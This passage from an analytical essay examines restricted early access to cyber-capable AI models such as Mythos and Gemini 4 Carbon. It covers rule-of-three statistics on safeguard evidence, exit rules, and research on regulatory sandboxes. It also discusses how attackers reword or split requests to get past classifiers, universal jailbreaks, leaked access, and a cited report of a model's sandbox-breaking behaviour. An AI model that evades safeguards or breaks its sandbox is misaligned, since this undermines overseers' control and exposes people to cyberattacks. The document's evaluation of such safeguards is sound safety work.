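A hash can't show that a finding is real before Anthropic reveals the finding. The ledger also works only if the company keeps it up to date, which it did not do at first. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found in June that the ledger had not changed since its launch almost three weeks earlier, and that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published. From January 2027, outsiders should get details sooner, because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others.

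The ledger doesn't cover the partners' findings, so Schneier's objection applies most strongly to the total of 129,000. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators and open-source maintainers, so some outsiders can see them. An independent auditor could also inspect partners' records in confidence and publish only the totals. This would give the public better evidence than a survey without putting users in more danger.

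### The rule of three

The Glasswing totals measure what the model found. A developer considering a wider release also needs to know how often the model would cause harm. The best result a trial can produce is that no harm occurred, and statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of harm could still be after such a result.

Suppose that every use of a model has the same small probability *p* of causing an incident, and that the uses are independent of one another. The probability of getting through *n* uses without an incident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

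(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, the trial would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one incident.

One million uses without an incident put the upper limit on the incident rate at about three per million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 incidents. This is not a forecast, and the true rate could be zero, but the trial cannot rule out that many. To lower the limit to ten per billion, the developer would need 300 million uses without an incident, which is no longer a small trial. A single incident in the first million would raise the limit to about 4.7 per million.

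The calculation also assumes that someone notices every incident. If monitoring catches only one in ten, a million uses with no recorded incidents could still mean a true rate of about 30 per million, or 30,000 in a billion. Misuse of a cyber model may be especially easy to miss, because a stolen password or a hidden program can go undetected for months.

Independence is a strong assumption too. If 50 organisations each run the same scanning script 20,000 times, the trial records a million uses. But if each organisation's runs all succeed or fail together, the trial has tested only 50 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 6% rather than three per million.

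The same problem affects CyScenarioBench, where Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts made without special access. The upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6% if the attempts were independent, but about 26% if the five attempts at each challenge always had the same outcome. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/*n*.) The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a failure rate high enough to be very useful to a persistent attacker.

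### Why defenders are a poor sample of the public

Even if a trial is perfectly monitored and its uses are independent, its results apply only to people like those who took part. The public, unlike Glasswing's handpicked partners, includes some people who want to break into other people's computers.

The overall rate of incidents after a general release would be roughly

(1 − *q*) × *b* + *q* × *a*

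where *q* is the share of requests that come from attackers, *b* is the incident rate for everyone else, and *a* is the rate at which attackers' requests succeed in causing harm. If ordinary users behave like defenders, a million clean uses by defenders limit *b* to about three per million. They say nothing about *a*, because the trial contained no attackers.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and that 1% of attackers' requests get past the safeguards and cause harm. A billion requests would then include 100,000 from attackers and lead to 1,000 incidents, on top of any that ordinary users cause. If 20% got through, there would be 20,000. A trial with no incidents is consistent with either outcome, and extending it to ten million or a hundred million uses by defenders would not help to show which to expect.

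Attackers also learn from failure. Someone whose request fails can reword it, split it into harmless-looking parts or try another account, then share whatever works. Attackers' success rate may therefore rise after release, but the rule of three is valid only if that rate stays constant.

Vetted users are not only different people from the public but also get different access. In the Cyber Verification Program that absorbed Glasswing, upper-tier members work with most of the automatic blocks removed, so a year of good behaviour by them doesn't show whether those blocks work. Anthropic seems to have recognised this when it launched Glasswing, since it planned to test and improve new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk than Mythos Preview. This exposes the safeguards to the public, including attackers, while limiting the damage if they fail. But attackers may put less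 effort into getting around safeguards on a weaker model, so success there is only partial evidence that the safeguards would work on a stronger one.

Skill is another difference, as it may have been in the browser pilot. The curl team recognised that one of its 45 reports recommended a dangerous change, and ignored the recommendation. A less experienced maintainer might have accepted the change, which would then have caused harm. Experts may also correct such faults without telling the developer.

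The bias can make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make its safeguards look more disruptive than they are for most customers. Defenders routinely handle malware and attack code, so they trigger cyber safeguards far more often than most people do. A developer that measured needless refusals only among defenders would greatly overestimate how often the average customer would encounter one.

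### Which questions restricted use can answer

Restricted use is a good way to find out whether a model is useful for its intended work. Partners could try Mythos Preview on large, messy codebases they already understood, and could tell real flaws from false alarms. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, although Anthropic had mainly intended it for finding bugs. These are the partners' own accounts, relayed by Anthropic, but the partners were in a good position to judge these matters.

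Early use can also show how a system affects the people around it. A laboratory test can count the flaws a model finds, but it would not have revealed that maintainers would ask Anthropic to send fewer reports. Garrity estimated that passing on all 23,019 findings would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first two months. By contrast, business customers of Claude Security used a generally available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely, according to Anthropic, because they were fixing their own code. The comparison suggests that the delay in open-source software comes mostly from volunteers' limited time and the need to coordinate with them. In October, Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

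Partners' experience is less informative about organisations with fewer resources. A large software company can assign engineers to a backlog of urgent repairs, but a small water utility may have nobody to install the updates. The developer could learn how such organisations cope by admitting enough of them during restricted use and tracking what they do with the results.

Studying deliberate misuse requires adversarial testing, in which skilled people try to make the system fail. Testers can disguise a request to attack a hospital as a training exercise, take over a test account, or spread an operation across several conversations to see whether monitoring connects them. They should face the same safeguards as the public would and be free to adapt after each failure. Anthropic's attacks on its browser extension were closer to this kind of testing than anything its 1,000 pilot users did.

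The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks showed that Mythos Preview could carry out a complete operation. This capability test gave an idea of how much harm a successful attacker could do, but it did not measure how often the safeguards would stop one. A developer needs both results, since a filter's failures matter little on a weak model but a great deal on one that can attack a network from start to finish.

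Adversarial tests also have limits. A team of 20 testers with a month to work will miss methods that thousands of attackers discover in a year, and if the testers find nothing, the rule of three applies to their attempts too. In June, two months into Glasswing, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model, and that it knew of no other developer that did. More use by trusted defenders could not have changed that assessment by itself.

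## How restrictions end or fail

A developer can end a restriction by making the whole model generally available, or by splitting it into a heavily guarded version for the public and a less guarded one for vetted users. Anthropic took the second route on 9 June 2026, when it put a guarded version on general sale a week after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards for such a model. A developer can also keep the restriction permanently, or lose control of access when people it never chose get in. These outcomes can overlap. Google recently made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available, for example, but still reserves a cyber version of it for approved organisations.

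### Thirteen days with Gemini 4 Carbon

Google first offered Carbon, its most capable model at the time, to selected cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program on 28 October 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) had announced the program in September with more than 650 partners. It described early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders could secure their systems before attackers had the same capabilities. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* resemble Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give the cyber models only to their internal security teams, must track who uses them, and may not share or resell access.

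Google planned to gather feedback and refine the safeguards before releasing Gemini 4 Carbon more widely, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). On 10 November, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to AI Ultra, which starts at $100 a month in the US. Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026) notes that Google gave no timeline for cheaper plans. The November release still counts as general availability because any customer can pay and accept the standard terms.

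Thirteen days can be enough for work that goes faster with more people or computers. A few hundred organisations could manage a million uses in that time, or about 77,000 a day, although automated scans would not be independent in the way the rule of three requires. Adversarial testing is also easy to divide up. In the nine working days before the release, 42 full-time testers could have put in about 3,000 hours.

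Repairs are harder to speed up. Anthropic put the average repair time for serious open-source flaws at two weeks. At that rate, a defender who found a flaw with Carbon on the first day would have finished fixing it a day after the public release, and users would still have had to install the update. The adaptation window was therefore very short, unless the public version's safeguards kept attackers from using Carbon's cyber skills.

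Much of what Google reported from early use was about the model's usefulness. Its first users quickly found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not know about, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. One company found several at two large providers of online software in under two hours, work that would normally take weeks, according to Dutchcowboys' *Google onthult zijn nieuwe 'frontier'-AI-model Gemini 4 Carbon*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* that Google's own researchers used agents built on Carbon to prove security guarantees for code from the messaging service Signal. These results are a good reason to give defenders the model, but they don't show how well its safeguards work against attackers.

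Google said that its protections block 99% of offensive uses, according to Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon disponibile per tutti*. The figure probably comes from tests, since Google had vetted the early users to keep attackers out. A 99% block rate also offers less protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Other safety results that Google cited, such as Carbon's resistance to every attack in a prompt injection benchmark, were already available on 28 October, so they cannot have come from the preview.

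The best argument for such a short preview is that Carbon's safeguards were only partly new. They built on those of Gemini 4 Argon, a less capable model that Google had also given to selected defenders first, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. Argon had been on general release since mid-October, so by 10 November the public, including attackers, had had about four weeks to try to bypass its safeguards.

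However, Google seems to have decided before the preview began to release the model quickly. On 28 October its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised "wider availability soon" in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*. He did not name any finding that would delay the release. Feedback from the preview could still have changed details of the safeguards, but probably only a serious problem would have changed the date.

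### One model in two versions

Anthropic's public model, Claude Fable 5, and its restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers on Fable to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. At launch, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A programmer building an online shop would seldom notice the safeguards, but a biologist would get the weaker model for most research questions.

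The split let Anthropic release most of the model's abilities without first deciding who should have the dangerous ones. But it also made misuse simpler in one respect, because an attacker no longer has to get into an approved account, as they did with Mythos Preview. Anyone can buy access to Fable, and an attacker who gets past its classifiers has a model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos.

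The evidence for the classifiers came mainly from adversarial tests. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. An outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests, and Fable complied with none of them, with or without the use of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

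The rule of three also applies to hours of testing. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one put the upper limit on that rate at about one every 333 hours. At that limit, 1,000 equally skilled attackers who spent three hours each would find about nine. Anthropic acknowledges that it probably cannot prevent all universal jailbreaks. It wants to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. For this purpose, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including business customers' data, for 30 days.

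Glasswing contributed less to the decision than the order of events suggests. Its partners had spent two months with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and received Mythos 5 on the same day the public received Fable 5. Their experience was still relevant, because Anthropic expected them to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. But they had worked with reduced safeguards, and the public release depended on new ones.

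### What 55% fewer blocks measures

Anthropic deliberately made Fable's first safeguards too strict and has since relaxed them. Interventions on medical and biology questions fell by 85% with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests in the Claude app, the coding tool Claude Code and Anthropic's Cowork product. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks on cyber requests fell by about 60% and on biology requests by about 40%.

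The 55% figure covers all blocks, whether or not the request was dangerous. Suppose Fable 5.1 blocked 100 requests, ten of them dangerous. Given the same requests, Fable 5.2 would block about 45. Those 45 might include all ten dangerous requests or none of them, and the total would not show which. The drop alone would prove that Fable 5.2 let dangerous requests through only if more than 45 of the original 100 were dangerous.

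Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders could check this if Anthropic published the share of attacks each version stops in the same adversarial test and the share of harmless requests each version blocks. A better classifier can improve on both measures, while one that is only more lenient blocks fewer harmless requests but also stops fewer attacks.

Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. But each time Anthropic relaxes the restrictions, some work that required the restricted version becomes possible on the public one. The split may therefore prove to be a gradual general release, although Anthropic has not committed to ending it.

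### Restriction without an end date

Some models stay restricted until a newer one replaces them. Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it offered the partners Mythos 5 as an upgrade after two months. OpenAI keeps its specialised cyber models in its upper Daybreak tier. Google also restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. It later reserved the successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for Fairwind. The specialised cyber version of Carbon also remains in that programme, according to menow.fr's *Gemini 4 Carbon arrive dans l’application Google*.

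Permanent restriction makes sense for a model that differs from the public one mainly because it refuses less, since such a model would help attackers a lot and offer most customers little. The developer must keep vetting and monitoring users for as long as the model is dangerous. It must also justify the restriction to the defenders it leaves out, which is difficult without detailed results. TechRepublic notes that Google had not published false-positive rates for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the share of its patches that maintainers accepted, or independent tests in live systems.

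A restricted model's advantage may also be temporary. In September, according to SiliconANGLE, the restricted model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws in C and C++ code. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models, scored 83.6%. When the scores are this close, access to the restricted model is valuable mainly because that model refuses fewer requests.

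### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, so the extent of the access is unclear. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it.

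David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought such a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If, for example, 5,000 people can use a model and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 500 people, it would be about 5%. A developer that admits more defenders must accept a greater risk of leaks or require stronger security from each of them. Lindner also inferred that China already had the model, but the incident does not establish that.

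The damage from a failed restriction depends on what outsiders get. A developer can close a stolen account and search the logs for misuse, but it cannot recall stolen weights. Distillation falls in between. The developer can cut off a rival that has been training its own model on Claude's answers, but the rival keeps whatever that model has already learned.

An undetected leak also undermines decisions about ending the restrictions. The developer may treat a preview with no reported incidents as evidence about vetted defenders when other people have been using the model too. It would then be wrong about who had access and might also have missed any harm the unvetted users caused.

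### Checking the 6-to-12-month forecast

Even a restriction that prevents every leak loses much of its value once people can get a comparable model elsewhere. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. That period began in December 2026 and runs to June 2027.

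On some measures, Google and OpenAI caught up sooner. In September, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find flaws, between Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals also improved at exploiting flaws. In October, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to Hindustan Times. But both companies put safeguards on their public models, so these releases do not amount to the danger that Anthropic described.

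Open-weight models are closer to that danger, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters and monitoring. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kimi scored 46 and Carbon scored 59 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

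Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of a Mythos-class model, scored 49 on the same index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Kimi, an open-weight model, was therefore much closer to Fable, only three points behind. The comparison is rough because an older model answers some requests in Fable's place, which may lower Fable's score, and because the index measures much more than cyber skills.

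Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous version's 33%. Users might also restore some of the missing skill with further training, which researchers have used to make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda.

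By early December, the forecast had come true ahead of schedule for two large rivals that use safeguards, but it was still uncertain for open-weight models. Kimi's hacking score is high enough to worry defenders, but it doesn't show that the model can carry out a complete multistep attack of the kind Mythos Preview completed in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Three companies are also fewer than the "many" that Anthropic expected.

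The forecast also offers a rough idea of how much time a restriction can give defenders. If open-weight models catch up in June 2027, they will have had 14 months since the Glasswing announcement. After the first seven months, maintainers were known to have patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. More time helps only if people use it to make repairs, and at that pace most of the reported flaws would still lack a known patch after 14 months.

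### What an exit rule would specify

An exit rule is a commitment, made before restricted access begins, about what will end it. It specifies what evidence the developer will collect, what threshold the evidence must meet, who decides, and how the developer will reverse the decision if it proves wrong. The stopping rules in pilots are a simple version, but they usually cover only when to end a trial early, while an exit rule also covers when the developer may widen access.

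For a model like Carbon, the developer might promise to keep the restrictions until outside testers had spent 3,000 hours attacking the public safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. That would put the upper limit on the rate of discovery at about one per 1,000 hours of similar effort. The developer might also wait until partners had repaired 80% of the critical flaws they found in the first month. A safety committee independent of the product team would decide when to lift the restrictions and publish its reasons. If someone later found a universal jailbreak, the developer would limit the affected abilities to vetted users within 24 hours until it had fixed the problem. These thresholds are debatable, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept to them.

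Google and Anthropic have published parts of such a rule.

| | Google on Gemini 4 Carbon | Anthropic on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Feedback from early users, benchmark results and the share of offensive uses blocked | A bug bounty, outside and internal testing, and the share of sessions affected by the safeguards |
| Threshold | Refined safeguards, with no figure set in advance | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably, with no figure set in advance |
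| Decision-maker | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases | The launch announcement names no person or body |
| Way back | Google monitors use after launch and can act against accounts | Anthropic can adjust the classifiers and detect new jailbreaks, but the announcement sets no trigger for withdrawing the model |

The most important problem is that Anthropic had set no public threshold for adequate safeguards. When it went from lacking adequate safeguards to having them within a week, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had reached the original standard or Anthropic had lowered it. The change may have an innocent explanation, since the company had been improving its safeguards for months and may have completed the last tests that week.

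Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on Carbon's predecessor, covers independent testing and assessments against set levels of dangerous capability. These levels help a developer decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. An exit rule would also have to specify how strong those safeguards must be before the public can use the model. Google at least identifies the forum that approves releases, so outsiders know which body to hold responsible.

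A label such as "preview" has no clear meaning unless the developer states what would end it. In 2025 Google applied the label to Gemini 2.5 Pro while making the model widely available to US college students. Fortune reported criticism from the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston, who thought Google might not have finished its safety testing, or might be withholding the results until it released the model to all users. If Google had published its conditions for ending the preview, people could have seen which tests remained.

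A developer can reverse a release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government ordered it to, and later restored them. But withdrawal becomes more disruptive as customers build products around the model. Publishing the conditions for withdrawal in advance would let customers prepare, for example by keeping an older model ready. A developer could also withdraw only the dangerous ability, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

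Developers have some good reasons to avoid rigid rules. A test can become outdated as attackers change their methods, and early users may reveal a danger that the rule does not cover. A developer could deal with both problems by promising not to release a system before it meets the published threshold, while keeping the right to delay the release for new reasons.

Competition is a harder problem, because a rule that requires a year of evidence is of little use if an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months. The rule could allow for this by specifying the tests on which a rival model must match the restricted one before the developer reconsiders the restriction. A developer that wanted to release early because of a rival would then have to show that the rival's model was comparable. OpenAI took rival models into account when it finished releasing GPT-2, but it had not said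 in advance how good they would have to be.

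## Effects on later adoption and competition

Even a short period of early access can affect who later buys an AI system and which companies profit from it. Suppose the triage company from the EU sandbox example tests its software in one emergency department for six months. Nurses tell the company that they keep missing the alerts for children, so it improves the alerts. Other hospitals and investors hear that a public authority admitted the company to the sandbox, and take this as a sign of quality. The company also signs contracts with five hospitals before its rivals have anything to show.

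Every later customer benefits if early deployment improves the product. But the authority's selection is a useful signal to buyers only if the authority chooses well, and a head start may only shift sales from one company to another.

The strongest evidence on these effects comes from finance, because the FCA publishes the names of the firms in its sandbox and commercial databases record how much capital those firms raise.

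### Funding after entry to the FCA's sandbox

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) follows British financial technology start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA admitted five groups of firms to its sandbox during that time, which allowed a comparison of firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. All of them eventually met the FCA's standard, so any differences are less likely to arise simply because sandbox firms are better than others. The main comparison covers 56 firms.

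After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not yet entered, a difference of about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the 6.1% average. A second comparison, with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same results. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

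The 15% figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on the unit of money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. Going from nothing to $1 million then adds 13.8 to the logarithm if amounts are in dollars, but only 0.7 if they are in millions. The two main results are also inconsistent if read as ordinary percentages, because a firm that raised money 50% more often, in rounds of the same size, would raise 50% more capital, not 15%. Methods designed for data with many zeros also gave positive results, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

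Cornelli and colleagues attribute the effect to the signal from admission and to the FCA's help with regulation. Young and small firms gained most, and the share of American investors rose, although they would have found it harder to judge a British start-up for themselves. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less advice. Funding also rose in the first quarter after entry, before the six-month test had produced results, so investors were probably responding to the FCA's decision to admit the firm.

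### Would the same firms have succeeded anyway?

The FCA chose firms for their innovation, so investors might have backed them without the sandbox. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) compares the fundraising of 38 sandbox start-ups with that of 38 others founded in the same year and industry, to try to separate the effect of the FCA's selection from the effect of taking part. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms' rate was 19.6% before entry and 16.2% afterwards, so they were already ahead before the sandbox could have helped them. Comparing earlier entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues had done, also showed no gain.

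These results don't rule out a benefit. In one of the adjusted estimates, entry lowered the chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error was about seven points either way, so a gain of 3.1 points is well within the range. The two teams also used different methods. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and its chief executive's gender, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated a single average effect. Hellmann and colleagues think this may explain part of the disagreement.

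Comparing early and late entrants has a weakness because firms choose when to apply. A start-up that has just finished its product may apply to the sandbox and approach investors in the same month. Its funding would then rise after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding before entry, but that check would not detect a change that coincided with entry.

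Selection could therefore explain the whole difference between sandbox firms and outsiders, and timing could explain some of the increase after entry. A modest, temporary boost still seems likely, because the firms that gained most were the ones investors knew least about, as would be expected if entry acted as a signal to investors. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive than comparable firms and patented more. Selection is a bigger problem for those findings, because the FCA was looking for innovative firms.

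### Mixed results on competition

Hellmann and colleagues found better evidence of benefits for firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two to three quarters, and more outside firms raised capital after a year. Outside firms may have been imitating those in the sandbox. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect similar terms. But the FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

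*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (Goo and Heo, 2020) compared nine countries that had introduced sandboxes with nine that had not. In the sandbox countries, venture investment in financial technology rose by an average of 37.7% and the average deal grew by 86.4%. Both increases were larger than in the other group. The number of deals did not rise significantly, so the extra money may have gone into larger deals without reaching more firms, which would do little to increase competition.

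Nine countries are too few to distinguish the effect of a sandbox from that of everything else a government does to attract such firms, and Goo and Heo accept that other factors may have contributed. Governments also use the word "sandbox" for very different schemes, so *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) separates live testing from advisory programmes, legal exemptions and innovation hubs before comparing European countries. In a student thesis on European countries, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found no significant link between sandboxes and investment in these firms.

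The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reviewed 73 sandboxes in 57 countries and found mixed results on competition. In one survey, about 55% of regulators named more competition and lower barriers to entry as a main benefit, but the chart of their answers is about the benefits of fintech, so it is unclear how much they credited sandboxes. The World Bank also warns that admission can become an unintended "stamp of approval", and that larger firms can more easily spare the time for an application that may fail. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, worry that looser rules for participants put their competitors at an unfair disadvantage. Ahern writes that a sandbox directly helps only the few firms it admits, whereas innovation hubs, which mainly give advice, may help far more firms.

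### What carries over to frontier AI

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the 15% and 50% increases as evidence that firms can comply with rules without giving up innovation, and argues that the same applies to AI. The argument is most plausible for the EU's AI sandboxes, which give priority to small companies that investors may know little about. The triage company might find it easier to raise money after a national authority admitted it. But a participant's legal costs may fall less than they did in the FCA's sandbox, because the FCA could waive some of its own rules and the AI Act's sandboxes cannot. Admission will also be a weaker signal to investors in countries that don't publish participants' names.

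The evidence is much less informative about restricted access to frontier models. Apple and JPMorganChase did not need Anthropic's approval to attract investors. Even in the FCA's sandbox, Cornelli and colleagues found no funding gain for firms affiliated with large listed companies, although they had data on only a few such firms. In addition, the FCA admits companies that want to sell something, whereas Anthropic mostly admits companies that want to use its model. A small security-testing firm might still win clients by telling them that Anthropic had approved it for Red Team Access.

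Capital is also an imperfect measure of adoption. A start-up can raise a large sum and never find customers, and an established company can put an AI model into every product it sells without raising any money. To learn whether early access speeds up adoption, researchers would have to measure customer numbers, usage or completed work.

### Claude Security's 2,100 patches

Anthropic opened its scanning tool, Claude Security, to all Enterprise plan customers on 30 April 2026. The company has reported that business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, and CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* notes that the tool did not use Mythos.

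The count of fixed flaws shows that businesses will quickly use AI to repair their own software. Without a comparison group, it doesn't show how many of these flaws they would have found and fixed with older tools. It also leaves out how serious the flaws were and how many companies took part. A hundred companies that each fixed 21 minor bugs would produce the same total as one company that fixed 2,100.

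Claude Security's own restricted preview began in February, before Project Glasswing. According to Techzine's *Anthropic Claude Security available to all Enterprise customers*, feedback from hundreds of organisations shaped the wider release. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Vulnerability Scanner in Enterprise Beta* (2026) describes some of the resulting features. Customers can schedule scans, check one part of a codebase at a time, send findings to the programs their engineers already use, and record why they dismissed a finding so the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

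This is reasonable evidence that early users improved the product, but it comes from the tool's own preview. Glasswing did produce tools that Anthropic offered to qualifying customers' security teams: the custom instructions that Anthropic and its partners had written for Mythos Preview; software that maps a codebase, divides up the scanning and sorts the findings; and a program that identifies likely targets for attack. But Anthropic announced this offer on 22 May, in the same post that reported the 2,100 patches, so the offer can't explain them.

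Glasswing may also have increased uptake through publicity. Anthropic says the project spurred many organisations to check their own code with public models. News of a model that could find flaws in every major system would give a security team good reason to try a scanner. If these organisations were responding to publicity about the danger, Anthropic might have achieved much the same result by publishing its test results without giving any partner access.

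Convenience is a simpler explanation. Enterprise customers already had contracts with Anthropic, and their administrators could turn on the scanner without building any software. Separating these causes would require comparing similar customers who differed in only one of them.

### Head starts for partners

Shinde reports in *Anthropic announces Claude Security beta for enterprise customers* that CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security and Palo Alto Networks were building Opus 4.7 into their security tools. All three were Glasswing launch partners, so they could study a much stronger model while designing products around the public one. SentinelOne was also building Opus 4.7 into its tools, but Anthropic did not name it as a launch partner. Unless SentinelOne was among the 40 or so other organisations with access, it had to guess what the next generation of models would be able to do.

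A partner can also make its existing products safer. After getting access, Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. This helps its customers but also gives buyers a reason to choose a large supplier over a smaller one that Anthropic did not invite. The larger supplier then earns more, can hire more engineers to act on AI findings, and looks more important when the next developer chooses its partners.

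This cycle depends on the head start lasting. By September, a general model from OpenAI scored about as well as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and by October smaller security firms could apply to Anthropic directly. A lead of about half a year may not matter much to a customer who signs a three-year contract in 2028, but it could matter a great deal if many customers choose a supplier during those months and then find it expensive to switch.

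Early access may also favour some countries. Anthropic said in May that it would expand Glasswing with critical partners, including the US and allied governments. It reserves the right to turn down organisations whose governments could force them to hand over access. The security reason for this is serious, because a hostile state could use the model for attacks. But a competent testing firm in such a country may lose clients to American competitors, even if it protects its account carefully.

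### Selling defences against a danger the seller describes

Anthropic makes a model that finds weaknesses, warns that similar models will make attacks much cheaper, and sells tools for finding the weaknesses first. It therefore gains if its customers overestimate the danger. Its post of 22 May contains the warning and an advertisement for Claude Security. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), also introduces the product with a warning that the next generation of models will be particularly good at exploiting flaws without human help.

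Security companies have always had a similar incentive, and it doesn't make their warnings false. The UK's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell Mythos Preview, found that the model could complete the institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic also gives some advice that earns the company nothing because following it doesn't require Claude, such as installing updates faster, requiring more than a password at login and keeping detailed logs. Some critics, such as the security vendor VulnCheck, also have commercial interests.

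The conflict of interest is more troubling when only Anthropic can check a claim. Customers can judge for themselves whether Claude Security finds real flaws in their code, but not how dangerous an unreleased model is, or whether Anthropic delays its release for safety reasons or because scarcity makes the model more attractive. Outside testers with no stake in sales can assess the danger, but the reason for a delay depends on the company's internal decisions.

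### Who benefits from safer software

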